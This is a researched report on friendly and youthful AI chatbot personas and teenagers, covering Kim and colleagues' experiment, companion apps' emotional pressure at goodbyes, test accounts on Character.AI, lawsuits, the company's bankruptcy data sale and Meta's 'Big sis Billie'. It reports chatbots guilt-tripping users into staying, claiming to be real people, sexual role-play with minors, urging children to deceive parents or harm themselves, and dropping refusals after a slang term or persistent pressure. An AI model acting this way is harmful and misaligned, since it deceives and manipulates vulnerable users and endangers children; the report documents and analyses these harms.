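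Kim and colleagues conclude that the friendly style increased closeness, human-likeness, liking and trust, but that children found the two chatbots similarly helpful. The finding on helpfulness is doubtful. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant (p = 0.082), but it was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant (p = 0.015). Similarly, partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation an effect accounts for, was 0.25 for closeness and only 0.018 for human-likeness, although the two differences are almost equal. These mismatches probably come from how the analysis adjusted for the children's age and gender and their parents' education. The unadjusted averages suggest that children found the friendly chatbot somewhat better on every measure, including helpfulness.

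The children then chose the chatbot they would prefer to use, and the parents chose one for their child. Excluding people who were unsure or wanted neither (31 of them children), 66.8% of children and 53.4% of parents chose the friendly chatbot, while 13.8% of children and 28.8% of parents chose the machine-like one. The rest liked both equally. With everyone counted, about 60% of children and half of parents chose the friendly one.

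Parents were more cautious than their children but far from hostile. Many parents who chose the machine-like chatbot wanted it to remind children that AI has no real feelings. Those who chose the friendly one often had a lonely or anxious child in mind. Several children also said they appreciated the machine-like chatbot's honesty.

### Which children preferred the friendly chatbot?

Children who preferred the friendly style had somewhat worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the machine-like style. They also had worse peer relationships than children who liked both chatbots equally. The groups did not differ significantly in depressive symptoms, and the differences in social isolation were too small to be reliable.

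Kim and colleagues describe the friendly style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents, but the children who preferred it scored close to average. They averaged 51.3 for anxiety and 46.6 for the quality of family relationships, on scales where the reference population has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The roughly 35 children who preferred the machine-like chatbot were calmer than average, scoring 44.9 for anxiety. The result could mean that typical children like warmth and a small, relaxed minority don't need it.

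Boys rated the friendly chatbot slightly higher than girls did on all five measures (correlations of 0.12 to 0.16), while ratings of the machine-like one did not differ by gender. In *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, a summary of a survey of nearly 2,850 teenagers, the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital also singles out boys, along with daily users, when it asks how adults should support teenagers who use AI in more personal and emotional ways.

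### What a preference cannot show about harm

The experiment can't show whether children who prefer the friendly chatbot would be better or worse off for using it, because they only read and rated someone else's conversation with a chatbot. To find harm, researchers would have to follow children who use such a chatbot and measure things like how long they spend on it, whether they see their friends less and whether they act on bad advice.

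Trusting a chatbot becomes dangerous when its advice is wrong. Both chatbots in the experiment gave sensible advice, so a child who trusted it would probably have done fine. But the Oxford experiments on warmth found that training models to be warm made them less accurate. If both results hold for the same product, children would put more trust in a less accurate chatbot. Many of them would not expect mistakes, since only 35% of children in Common Sense Media's survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones.

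Children who use AI a lot are lonelier in surveys. Common Sense Media reports that 54% of daily users feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who use AI less than once a month or never. Average self-rated happiness was 7.9 out of 10 among daily users and 8.5 among children who never use AI. But "AI" here includes homework tools and search summaries, so these differences are not specific to AI companions. Gault reports that the young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend were also lonelier.

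Lonely children may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make children lonelier, or something else, such as trouble at home, may cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Gallup, the JED Foundation and Common Sense Media all say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest that children with worse mental health look for help from AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse.

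A trial could settle much of this by randomly giving teenagers a friendly or a plain version of the same chatbot for several months and comparing their friendships and mood. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people who used a chatbot with a relational style for a week felt a stronger bond with it than those who used a non-relational one. That suggests the closeness in Kim and colleagues' own ratings would also appear in real use, although a bond is not a measure of harm.

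### Why would a friendly chatbot appeal to teenagers?

People tend to like others who resemble them in age, interests and speech, and a company could use this by giving a chatbot a teenager's age and slang. Kim and colleagues' experiment does not test that idea, because the friendly chatbot has no stated age and its line about being proud of the pupil sounds more like an adult relative than a classmate. To test similarity, researchers would keep the warm wording and change only the claimed age or the slang. For a spoken character such as Duolingo's Lily, they could play the same script in a younger and an older synthetic voice. The children in Kim and colleagues' experiment only read text, so their ratings don't show what a teenage voice would add.

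Adolescents are also unusually sensitive to what people their age think of them. A friendly chatbot offers approval in almost every reply and does not ignore their ideas as classmates might. In Kim and colleagues' study, children with weaker friendships tended to prefer the friendly chatbot, which fits the theory that people use technology to make up for support they lack. But the experiment did not compare praise from a supposed 15-year-old with the same praise from an adult character, so teenagers may enjoy the approval whoever appears to give it.

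Younger teenagers may be more trusting. In Robb and Mann's survey, 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted the advice of AI companions, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. Kim and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between age and trust in the friendly chatbot (−0.15). Younger children also rated the machine-like chatbot slightly more likable and helpful than older children did, so they may think better of chatbots in general.

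The University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’* describes a study by Nomisha Kurian, a researcher at Cambridge. She argues that children are particularly likely to treat chatbots as lifelike confidantes, while the chatbots often fail to respond to children's needs. She calls this problem the "empathy gap". In one of her examples, from 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a 10-year-old to touch a live electrical plug.

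Alexa is neither a teenager nor a companion, so the example shows that a chatbot can endanger a child without a friendly persona. Kurian also argues that a persona that sounds understanding gives a child more reason to confide in a chatbot, even though the chatbot doesn't necessarily understand any better. In Common Sense Media's survey, 25% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said they sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people did. Kurian's cases show that chatbots do fail children in these ways, but not how often.

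The best-supported explanation is that when a machine talks, people respond to it as though it were a social partner. Kim and colleagues' ratings of human-likeness and the way people end their conversations both fit this explanation.

### What happens when users say goodbye?

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports goodbyes in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share rose with conversation length and passed half in some of the longest. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave, so the chatbot can produce a reply that discourages them from leaving.

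To see how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the team had GPT-4o pose as a user on six of them. After four exchanges, it sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and two researchers classified the replies, 200 from each app. The replies put emotional pressure on the user 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. Flourish never did this. The farewells were scripted and followed very short chats, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells", so real users may get such replies more or less often.

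The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. They had 1,161 American adults (average age 42) talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave either an ordinary goodbye or one of five replies taken from the apps, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The last column of the table gives their answers.

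| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

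All five replies kept people talking longer than an ordinary goodbye. The hint worked best, holding people about six times as long without making them significantly more likely to want to quit, which makes it the most attractive of the five for a company. People stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. In another experiment with 1,160 adults, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

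The extra time averaged under two minutes, even for the hint. Part of the effect comes from people replying to "I want to say one more thing" to find out what it is. But a companion app could do this at the end of every conversation.

The team also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing after one of the five replies. Three-quarters of them said again that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. Even when Jessie said it existed only for them, about half of those who replied were polite. One participant told it, "You take care of yourself too". These adults knew they were talking to a program but still behaved as if they might offend it.

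All the participants in these experiments were adults, so the figures don't apply directly to teenagers. A 14-year-old may find it harder to stop talking to a character that claims to be a friend, especially one of the same age. Teenagers might also be quicker to laugh at a needy chatbot. The experiments did not vary Jessie's age, and a character of any age could use all five replies. Flourish's result suggests that a company can offer a companion that doesn't use them.

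### What do teenagers gain?

The clearest benefit teenagers report is practising social skills. Of the 758 companion users in Robb and Mann's survey, 39% said they had used a social skill in real life after practising it with a companion. The most common skill was starting a conversation (18%), followed by giving advice (14%) and expressing emotions (13%). Girls were more likely than boys to report using a skill they had practised (45% to 34%). But 60% of users said they did not use companions to practise social skills.

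The children who most need practice also seem more likely to use AI for it. Common Sense Media found that 47% of AI users who struggle to make friends had used AI to practise conversations or social skills, compared with 37% of those who make friends easily. These figures are self-reported, and neither survey measured whether the children's skills improved or whether they would have learned as much by talking to classmates.

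Teenagers' willingness to confide in a companion chatbot is harder to judge. In Robb and Mann's survey, 12% of companion users said they could tell a companion things they wouldn't tell friends or family, and 33% had discussed something serious with one instead of with a person. Confiding in a companion helps a teenager who would otherwise have told nobody, but it may be a loss for one who would otherwise have told a parent.

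Much depends on how the chatbot responds to what children tell it. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health support, compared with 48% among those who often or sometimes felt lonely. These referrals are useful, though not every conversation calls for one. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK because he was afraid of failing a chemistry test. However, 17% of children who used chatbots had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of them had told a trusted adult.

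There is less evidence on comprehension. Half of the teenagers in McClain and colleagues' survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful for schoolwork, and only 3% found them of little or no help. But the question was about chatbots in general, so the answers are no evidence that a teenage character explains schoolwork better than a plain one. Kim and colleagues' ratings of helpfulness are more relevant to style, but they measure impressions rather than what the children understood. Researchers could measure comprehension by giving teenagers the same explanation in slang and in standard English and testing them on it.

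Talking to a companion can also make people feel less lonely, mainly because they feel heard, according to earlier research by De Freitas and colleagues. The data included 314 people who talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. Kim and colleagues describe this research as evidence about adults. A week is also too short to show whether a lonely teenager would go on to make friends or settle for the chatbot.

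Robb and Mann recommend that nobody under 18 use AI companions in their current state, partly because the companions gave dangerous replies in Common Sense Media's tests. They still want companies to support some features that teenagers find useful, such as conversation practice for people with social anxiety and help with learning a language. A chatbot could offer these features without claiming to be the user's friend.

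## What happened when minors talked to user-made characters on Character.AI?

Adult researchers posing as minors on Character.AI received hundreds of harmful replies, many of them romantic or sexual. Several families have alleged that similar conversations contributed to a child's death or self-harm. The clearest evidence concerns characters that claimed to be adults. Characters that act like friends raise another problem because they encourage children to confide in them, and the company stores what the children write. Since its bankruptcy in October 2026, the company has been trying to sell this data.

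### Who is responsible for a character?

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google to found Character Technologies in 2021, and the company opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. Users write most of the characters. They supply a name, a description and some example dialogue, as the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) explains. The company's model predicts what the character would say next, based on this definition and the conversation so far. The company also uses filters to block some messages.

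A user-made character can claim any age. Researchers for *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a report by the American advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, came across characters with the names, pictures and voices of young children. They did not test these characters, but warned that adults could use them to practise grooming. Graphika's *Character Flaws*, which covers harmful chatbots and the online communities that build them, has a section on sexualised characters presented as minors. Such characters are dangerous because of what adults do with them, even if no child uses the platform. A teenage character that talks to real teenagers raises separate questions.

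In each conversation, the creator has written the character, the user steers the plot, and the company supplies the model and the filters. The creator cannot see who will use the character, but the company knows the age on the user's account. Someone who writes an 18-year-old boyfriend may have adult users in mind, and only the company can notice that a 14-year-old is talking to him. The company could also check characters before other people use them. When the ParentsTogether researchers published their own character, it was available immediately, apparently without a safety review.

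This division of labour matters in court because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Kentucky argues that the law does not protect Character.AI because the company's own model writes the replies. That argument seems strong for the replies but weaker for a character's name and description, which a user wrote.

### What the test accounts found

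ParentsTogether Action ran its tests in 2025 with Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Adult researchers set up five accounts for invented children aged 12 to 15. The 12-year-old's account listed her age as 13, the platform's minimum, but the researcher told each character she was 12.

For each child, the researchers picked ten characters that might appeal to that child and had at least 5,000 user interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five. They dropped the characters that gave only perfunctory replies and talked to the remaining 26 for another 30 to 60 minutes each. In about 50 hours of conversation, they counted 669 harmful replies, or one every four and a half minutes.

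| Category | Harmful replies | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% | Romantic advances, requests to keep a relationship secret |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% | Claims to be human, encouragement to lie to parents |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | 15% | Threats with weapons, offers of drugs |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% | Advice to stop taking prescribed medication |
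| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% | Agreement with racist or sexist remarks |

The categories are broad, so the total combines very serious replies with fairly mild ones. Excessive praise counted as grooming, and "mimicking human connection" counted as emotional manipulation. The team did not report what share of all replies was harmful, though others could calculate it from the full transcripts it published.

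The method probably raised the count too. The researchers brought up sensitive subjects in some conversations, and they dropped the dull characters, which left those most likely to take the initiative. An adult looking for failures will also keep going when a real child might get bored or frightened and leave. But a lonely child might be easier to draw in than a researcher. The tests therefore cannot show how often real teenagers had such conversations.

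The researchers' tests show that the platform failed to act on the ages it was given. The accounts belonged to supposed minors and the researchers repeated the age in the chat, yet adult characters carried on with romantic and sexual role-play. Filters stopped some of the explicit messages. They also blocked one researcher's reference to self-harm and offered a helpline. But when the researcher used a slang term for self-harm, the message got past the filter, and a character based on Eeyore, the gloomy donkey from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, replied that it sounded nice.

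Persistent users could also get a character to drop a refusal. In a podcast by KQED, a public broadcaster in California, the journalist Morgan Sung and her sister, both adults, talked to a user-made version of Jacob Black from *Twilight*. The creator had made him the user's best friend, secretly in love with them. The character at first refused to let them drive after taking drugs, but he gave in after more pressure and some flirting, and told them not to tell their father. This was a single conversation, but it fits *CompanionSafe*'s finding that many failures come late in a conversation.

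### Did the characters' age or tone matter?

In the ParentsTogether tests, every grooming conversation involved a character with an adult persona. This result is partly due to how the researchers defined grooming. One criterion was a romantic conversation between an "adult-coded" character and the child, so the same conversation with a 15-year-old character might not have counted. The researchers also did not systematically compare adult and teenage characters, so the tests don't show that teenage characters are safer.

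A character's stated age often had little effect on its behaviour. When one researcher claimed to be 14, a boyfriend character that had just said it was 18 replied, "I didn't realize you were a year younger than me." It then suggested ways to deceive the child's parents. Another character, aged 21, guessed that a girl was 17 after she had told it she was 13. A third was supposed to be an adult but stopped responding as one. Age was evidently a story detail that did not limit what the characters could do. The boyfriend's mistake also suggests that a peer-like tone could add to the danger by making an adult's interest in a 14-year-old look like a romance between classmates.

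The characters' friendliness had mixed effects. A chatbot playing Gwen Stacy, a superhero in her late teens or early twenties, gave a user presented as a 14-year-old boy advice on finding friends. When he said he didn't need the children at school because he had her, the chatbot agreed that he needed no one else's validation. It later helped him plan how to sneak his phone into school so they could talk at lunch.

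Yet a character called Your Homework Helper did something similar without claiming to be young. It refused to buy the boy alcohol, but agreed to pose as a school friend in its messages so that his parents wouldn't worry. In both conversations the boy proposed the deception and the chatbot agreed, so a tendency to go along with users explains the behavior better than the character's age does.

After the researchers stopped replying, many characters, even the homework helper, also sent messages asking them to come back. The company probably built these messages into the platform, in which case changing a character's persona would not remove them.

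### Sewell Setzer and Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, Google and others. She alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot had drawn her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

The Kentucky Attorney General summarises Garcia's allegations. Within about two months of joining Character.AI, Setzer had become withdrawn and was having trouble at school. He talked to several characters from the television series *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he couldn't stop thinking about one of them, "Dany". Garcia alleged that the chatbot encouraged him to devote himself only to it. According to the police report, he was talking to it just before he died.

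Dany was a character from a fantasy series rather than a schoolmate who used slang, so the case is poor evidence about youthful voices. It is more relevant to romance and dependence, which a company can build into a character of any age.

Another family's case involves a more friend-like character. Juliana Peralta, who was 13, died by suicide in November 2023, and her parents sued in September 2025. The character she was closest to was Hero, one of a group of childhood friends in the video game *Omori*. According to a television report that Kentucky cites, she mentioned her suicidal intentions 55 times on the platform, and the app never alerted her parents. But her parents also allege that other characters had sexual conversations with her, so we can't separate the effect of a friendly character from the effects of the others.

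In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), another mother said her son lost 20 pounds, withdrew from his family and injured himself. She said she then discovered on his phone that chatbots had been abusing him for months, despite screen-time limits and parental controls. Unlike the tests, these accounts involve real children, but they come from grieving or frightened parents. A child may also turn to a chatbot because they are already struggling, though the conversations could have made things worse either way.

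Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots say. A federal judge rejected this argument in May 2025, as Futurism reported. The judge allowed the lawsuit to continue but did not decide whether the company was to blame for Setzer's death.

The company then asked to appeal immediately. According to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025), it argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive information from generative AI. This version of the defence rests on what people are free to read, so it doesn't require software to have rights of its own. It is not clear that such a right would stop a state from requiring safeguards for a 14-year-old.

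Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case in October. No jury heard her claims, and the judge's ruling on free speech does not bind courts in other cases.

### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first such suit by a state. Kentucky alleges that the company designed its characters to pass for human, knew they could harm children, and released them with poor filters and no effective age checks. According to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026), the state is seeking $2,000 per count and a court order against deceptive practices.

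Kentucky's case depends partly on the idea that a disclaimer cannot undo what a character says. Character.AI tells users that its characters are not real people. In a test described by KQED, a researcher posing as a 14-year-old pointed this out to a character, which replied that the notice was "just there as a legal statement" and that it was "100% real". In its complaint, Kentucky also cites the American Psychological Association's warning that young people are likely to be especially trusting of AI characters that present themselves as friends or mentors. Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which children trusted a friendly chatbot more than a machine-like one, partly supports this warning.

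Kentucky blacked out many of the examples in its original complaint, then filed a version without these redactions on 7 October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026, Reuters) describes the newer version, whose examples date from 2025. Kentucky alleges that one chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended starvation, and that another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025 a user complained to the company that a chatbot had turned aggressive and urged them to kill themselves.

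Eagerness to please does not explain the insults. The reply in the March complaint began "Bro I don't care", so casual language can accompany cruelty as well as warmth. Many users seek out hostile characters for role-play, and Wei and colleagues found that characters written as the user's enemy were among the less safe. The context of these chats therefore matters, but Horwitz reports that it is unclear. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children, but did not give everyone's age.

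Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried and failed to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026. The company had added safeguards by then, so the result may reflect real improvement, but one journalist's attempt is a weak test of a platform with millions of characters.

### How the company changed its service for teenagers

Character.AI first tried to make its chats safer for teenagers without ending them. In December 2024 it announced safety features that limited what users under 18 and the characters could write, and it told KQED that it had a version designed for them. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* found these safeguards easy to get around.

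In March 2025 Character.AI added a weekly report that tells parents how much time their child spends on the platform and with which characters. ParentsTogether Action noted that the teenager had to find the setting and enter a parent's email address. The feature therefore did little for the children most likely to hide their use. The report also left out the content of conversations, which gave teenagers some privacy but meant that it would not have alerted a parent to a dangerous exchange.

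On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 24 November and introduce age assurance. The change applied to every character, not only romantic or teenage ones. The company called the step more conservative than those of many of its peers.

One replacement was Stories, in which teenagers choose characters and set up a scenario for them to act out. The change could reduce dependence, because the characters talk mainly to each other and a teenager has less opportunity to confide in them. But Kentucky alleges that Stories still produced romantic and violent plots, and that children could return to open-ended chat by entering a false birth date. The state also cites a December 2025 television investigation in which researchers logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide-help message to continue chatting.

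### Where did the teenagers go?

Many minors seem to have stayed on the platform. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reported roughly 12 million monthly users in October 2026, including at least 2 million minors. That count does not distinguish minors who were using Stories from those who had found a way back to open-ended chat. Kentucky's complaint had cited more than 20 million monthly users, but that number came from a statistics website, so comparing the two figures is a poor way to measure how many people left.

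Users who left Character.AI had many alternatives. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that developers had launched dozens of small chatbot platforms since larger companies came under pressure to tighten their safeguards. One developer built a companion platform, Seewa AI, in three weeks. It told users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but the developer could read all of them.

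This evidence shows what was available but not where teenagers went. Some may have moved to a riskier service, while others may have switched to ChatGPT or spent more time with friends. Researchers would have had to survey the same teenagers before and after November 2025 to find out. Without such a study, it is impossible to say whether the restriction made teenagers safer overall, even if it made Character.AI safer.

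### Why a friendly character collects secrets

A friend-like character can get private information from a child just by asking how their day went and responding with sympathy. The character is available at night, never seems shocked, and will not tell anyone at school. Robb and Mann found that some teenagers feel able to tell a companion things they keep from friends and family. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's human-like design leads users into "divulging their most private thoughts and emotions".

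A character can also promise confidentiality that the company does not provide. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a Character.AI therapist character that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The promise would be just as false from a character presented as a friend of the user's own age. Nobody has measured how much more children told friendly characters on Character.AI than they would have told a plain chatbot.

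Whatever children confide to a Character.AI character becomes part of the company's records. The company linked chats to user profiles and internet addresses, and it assigned risk scores to users it had flagged. It might therefore hold both a child's message about self-harm and a label marking that child as vulnerable. Such labels can help a company send users to support services, but a careless or malicious buyer of the records could use them to find people who are easy to exploit.

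### The bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which lets it keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). He told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Lawsuits over children's safety contributed to its problems, but it had also struggled to make a profit.

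Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, excluding the chats. For the app and its user data, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the firm had been set up only the day before. The judge approved the choice on condition that the company reveal who was behind the firm. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The bid was $10 million in cash, plus an agreement to take on some liabilities.

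Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. oppose the terms of the sale. They say it includes the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them belonging to registered minors, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). The true number of minors is probably higher, because for years the company relied on the birth dates that users entered. The cash offer comes to about 48 cents per account if the app itself is assigned no value.

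The states object that a buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could use the chats however it liked. They also say the company promised users it would never sell their data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The company argues that its privacy policy permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). It has also said that the policy still protects users, who can delete their accounts. Even if the transfer is legal, a 13-year-old may not have understood that an investment firm could one day own their conversation with a supposed friend.

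The sale could weaken the safeguards as well as the privacy of the chats. Character.AI restricted minors' access voluntarily, and a new owner could reverse that decision, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

In November an independent privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, joined the case to advise the court on the sale. The auction was due on 1 December, and the following day Dupré reported that the company was still set to sell the data.

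Removing minors' chats from the sale would protect those records, but Character.AI also uses conversations to train its models. Jones argues that the court should find out how the company built those models before allowing a sale, because a model can retain personal information from its training data. The states have asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy such models. In one, the weight-loss company WW had to destroy any algorithms built with personal information that its Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13. A similar order could also affect Disney's deal if the technology it wants to license was trained on children's conversations.

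## What happened when large platforms launched young personas of their own?

Meta, Snap and xAI have all released characters they designed themselves, so they cannot blame users for creating them. The worst documented outcome was the death of a 76-year-old man who believed that one of Meta's characters was a real young woman. In most of these cases, the problems are easier to trace to what the company's rules allowed or how it handled users' ages than to a youthful manner. The objection to Meta's character Liv is instead that the company invented the life of a Black mother.

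### Big sis Billie and the death of Thongbue Wongbandue

In autumn 2023 Meta introduced 28 AI characters, many of them tied to celebrities. One of them, Billie, had the face of the model Kendall Jenner, and Meta promoted it as an older sister who gave advice. Meta expected teenagers to use the characters. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta planned to alert parents the first time their teenager talked to one.

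Meta deleted the characters less than a year later but kept a version called "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger, with a picture of a different dark-haired woman. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, describes the chatbot's conversation with Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired cook in New Jersey who had survived a stroke and had bouts of confusion.

His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo. He called Billie his sister and, according to Horwitz, never asked for romantic role-play. The chatbot flirted anyway and professed more than sisterly feelings. When he said they should wait and meet first, it proposed a visit. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it insisted that it was and gave him an address in New York. On the evening of 25 March 2025 he hurried out to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck.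 He died three days later.

The fall was an accident, but he was out that night only because of the invitation. He had not lived in New York for decades, and his wife couldn't think of anyone he knew there.

His daughter Julie thought Billie was telling him what he wanted to hear. That fits its assurances that it was real, but it fits the flirting less well, because the chatbot kept pressing after he had suggested waiting. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta characters still offered themselves as love interests unless the user firmly rebuffed them. They also often suggested meeting in person and claimed to be real people. Characters with different personas behaved the same way, so the older-sister role can't be the main cause.

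Billie's apparent youth may have made the invitation more attractive, though nobody can test that now. Wongbandue would have passed any age check, so protections for minors would not have helped him, and he needed a chatbot that did not claim to be a person.

Meta labeled Billie as AI, but not in a way that would help a confused man. A notice at the top of the chat said AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the name, near a blue tick Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. The chat was also in the same inbox as his messages from family and friends. Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher, told Horwitz that putting chatbots among private messages "adds an extra layer of anthropomorphization". The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* reported that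 Billie's Instagram profile was no longer active.

### What Meta's rules allowed chatbots to say to children

Reuters also obtained the rules behind this behaviour, an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and gave sample replies. It did forbid describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

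After Reuters asked about these passages, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. The passages seem unlikely to have been simply a mistake, because according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. In Meta's favour, the document described acceptable replies as not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the examples marked the limit of what a chatbot could say, though that limit was still far too loose for a child.

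Such a document can influence a model directly, because raters' choices shape its training. If the raters followed these rules, they would have had no reason to mark down a romantic reply to a 14-year-old.

The rules covered Meta's general assistant as well as its characters, so a chatbot without a youthful persona was also allowed to flirt with a minor. They also contradicted Meta's minimum age of 13, since one of their examples concerned an eight-year-old. In a September 2025 letter, Senator Markey noted that Meta supposedly keeps children off its platforms, yet the document gave examples involving them.

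Horwitz found nothing in the document that stopped chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing to meet. The document also didn't require them to be accurate. When his report appeared in August 2025, Meta had corrected the rules on children but still allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults, leaving in place much of what had misled Wongbandue.

Commercial pressure is one likely reason the rules were so permissive. Two people who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the companions boring. Meta did not comment on this.

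### The Wall Street Journal's tests

In April 2025, four months before the rules became public, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's assistant and characters made by users had engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, in some cases using celebrity voices that Meta had paid for. Its reporters had held hundreds of conversations with the chatbots over several months. The newspaper also reported that Meta staff had raised concerns.

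Meta called the tests manufactured and estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to users under 18 over 30 days. Reporters who look for failures will find more of them than ordinary teenagers do, as in the Character.AI tests. But 0.02% is 200 replies in every million, which could affect many children on services as large as Meta's. The figure also covers all users under 18 together, so a few teenagers may have received most of the sexual replies.

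After the tests, Meta stopped minors' accounts from engaging in sexual role-play with the assistant and restricted what the celebrity voices could say. This suggests it could have done so earlier, since it already had a record of which accounts were registered to minors.

The tests drew wider protests. In May 2025, more than 80 organisations joined a campaign by Fairplay, an American child-advocacy group, to stop Meta from offering such chatbots to children. In an August letter to AI companies, 44 attorneys general noted that many of them had already written to Meta in May about sexualised content from its celebrity personas.

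### What can teenagers use on Meta's platforms now?

Meta first tried to make its characters safer for teenagers and then withdrew them. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes the company's promise to stop its chatbots from having sexualised conversations with minors. In October 2025, Meta previewed controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with characters.

On 23 January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters in all its apps worldwide, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reported that the restriction would also cover people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's software classifies as teenagers. Teenagers kept access to the general assistant.

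Meta intends to bring the characters back. It is building a version for teenagers that will keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies, according to Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*. A lonely teenager can still come to rely on a character that discusses football every evening, and that risk will depend largely on whether Meta also limits claims of friendship.

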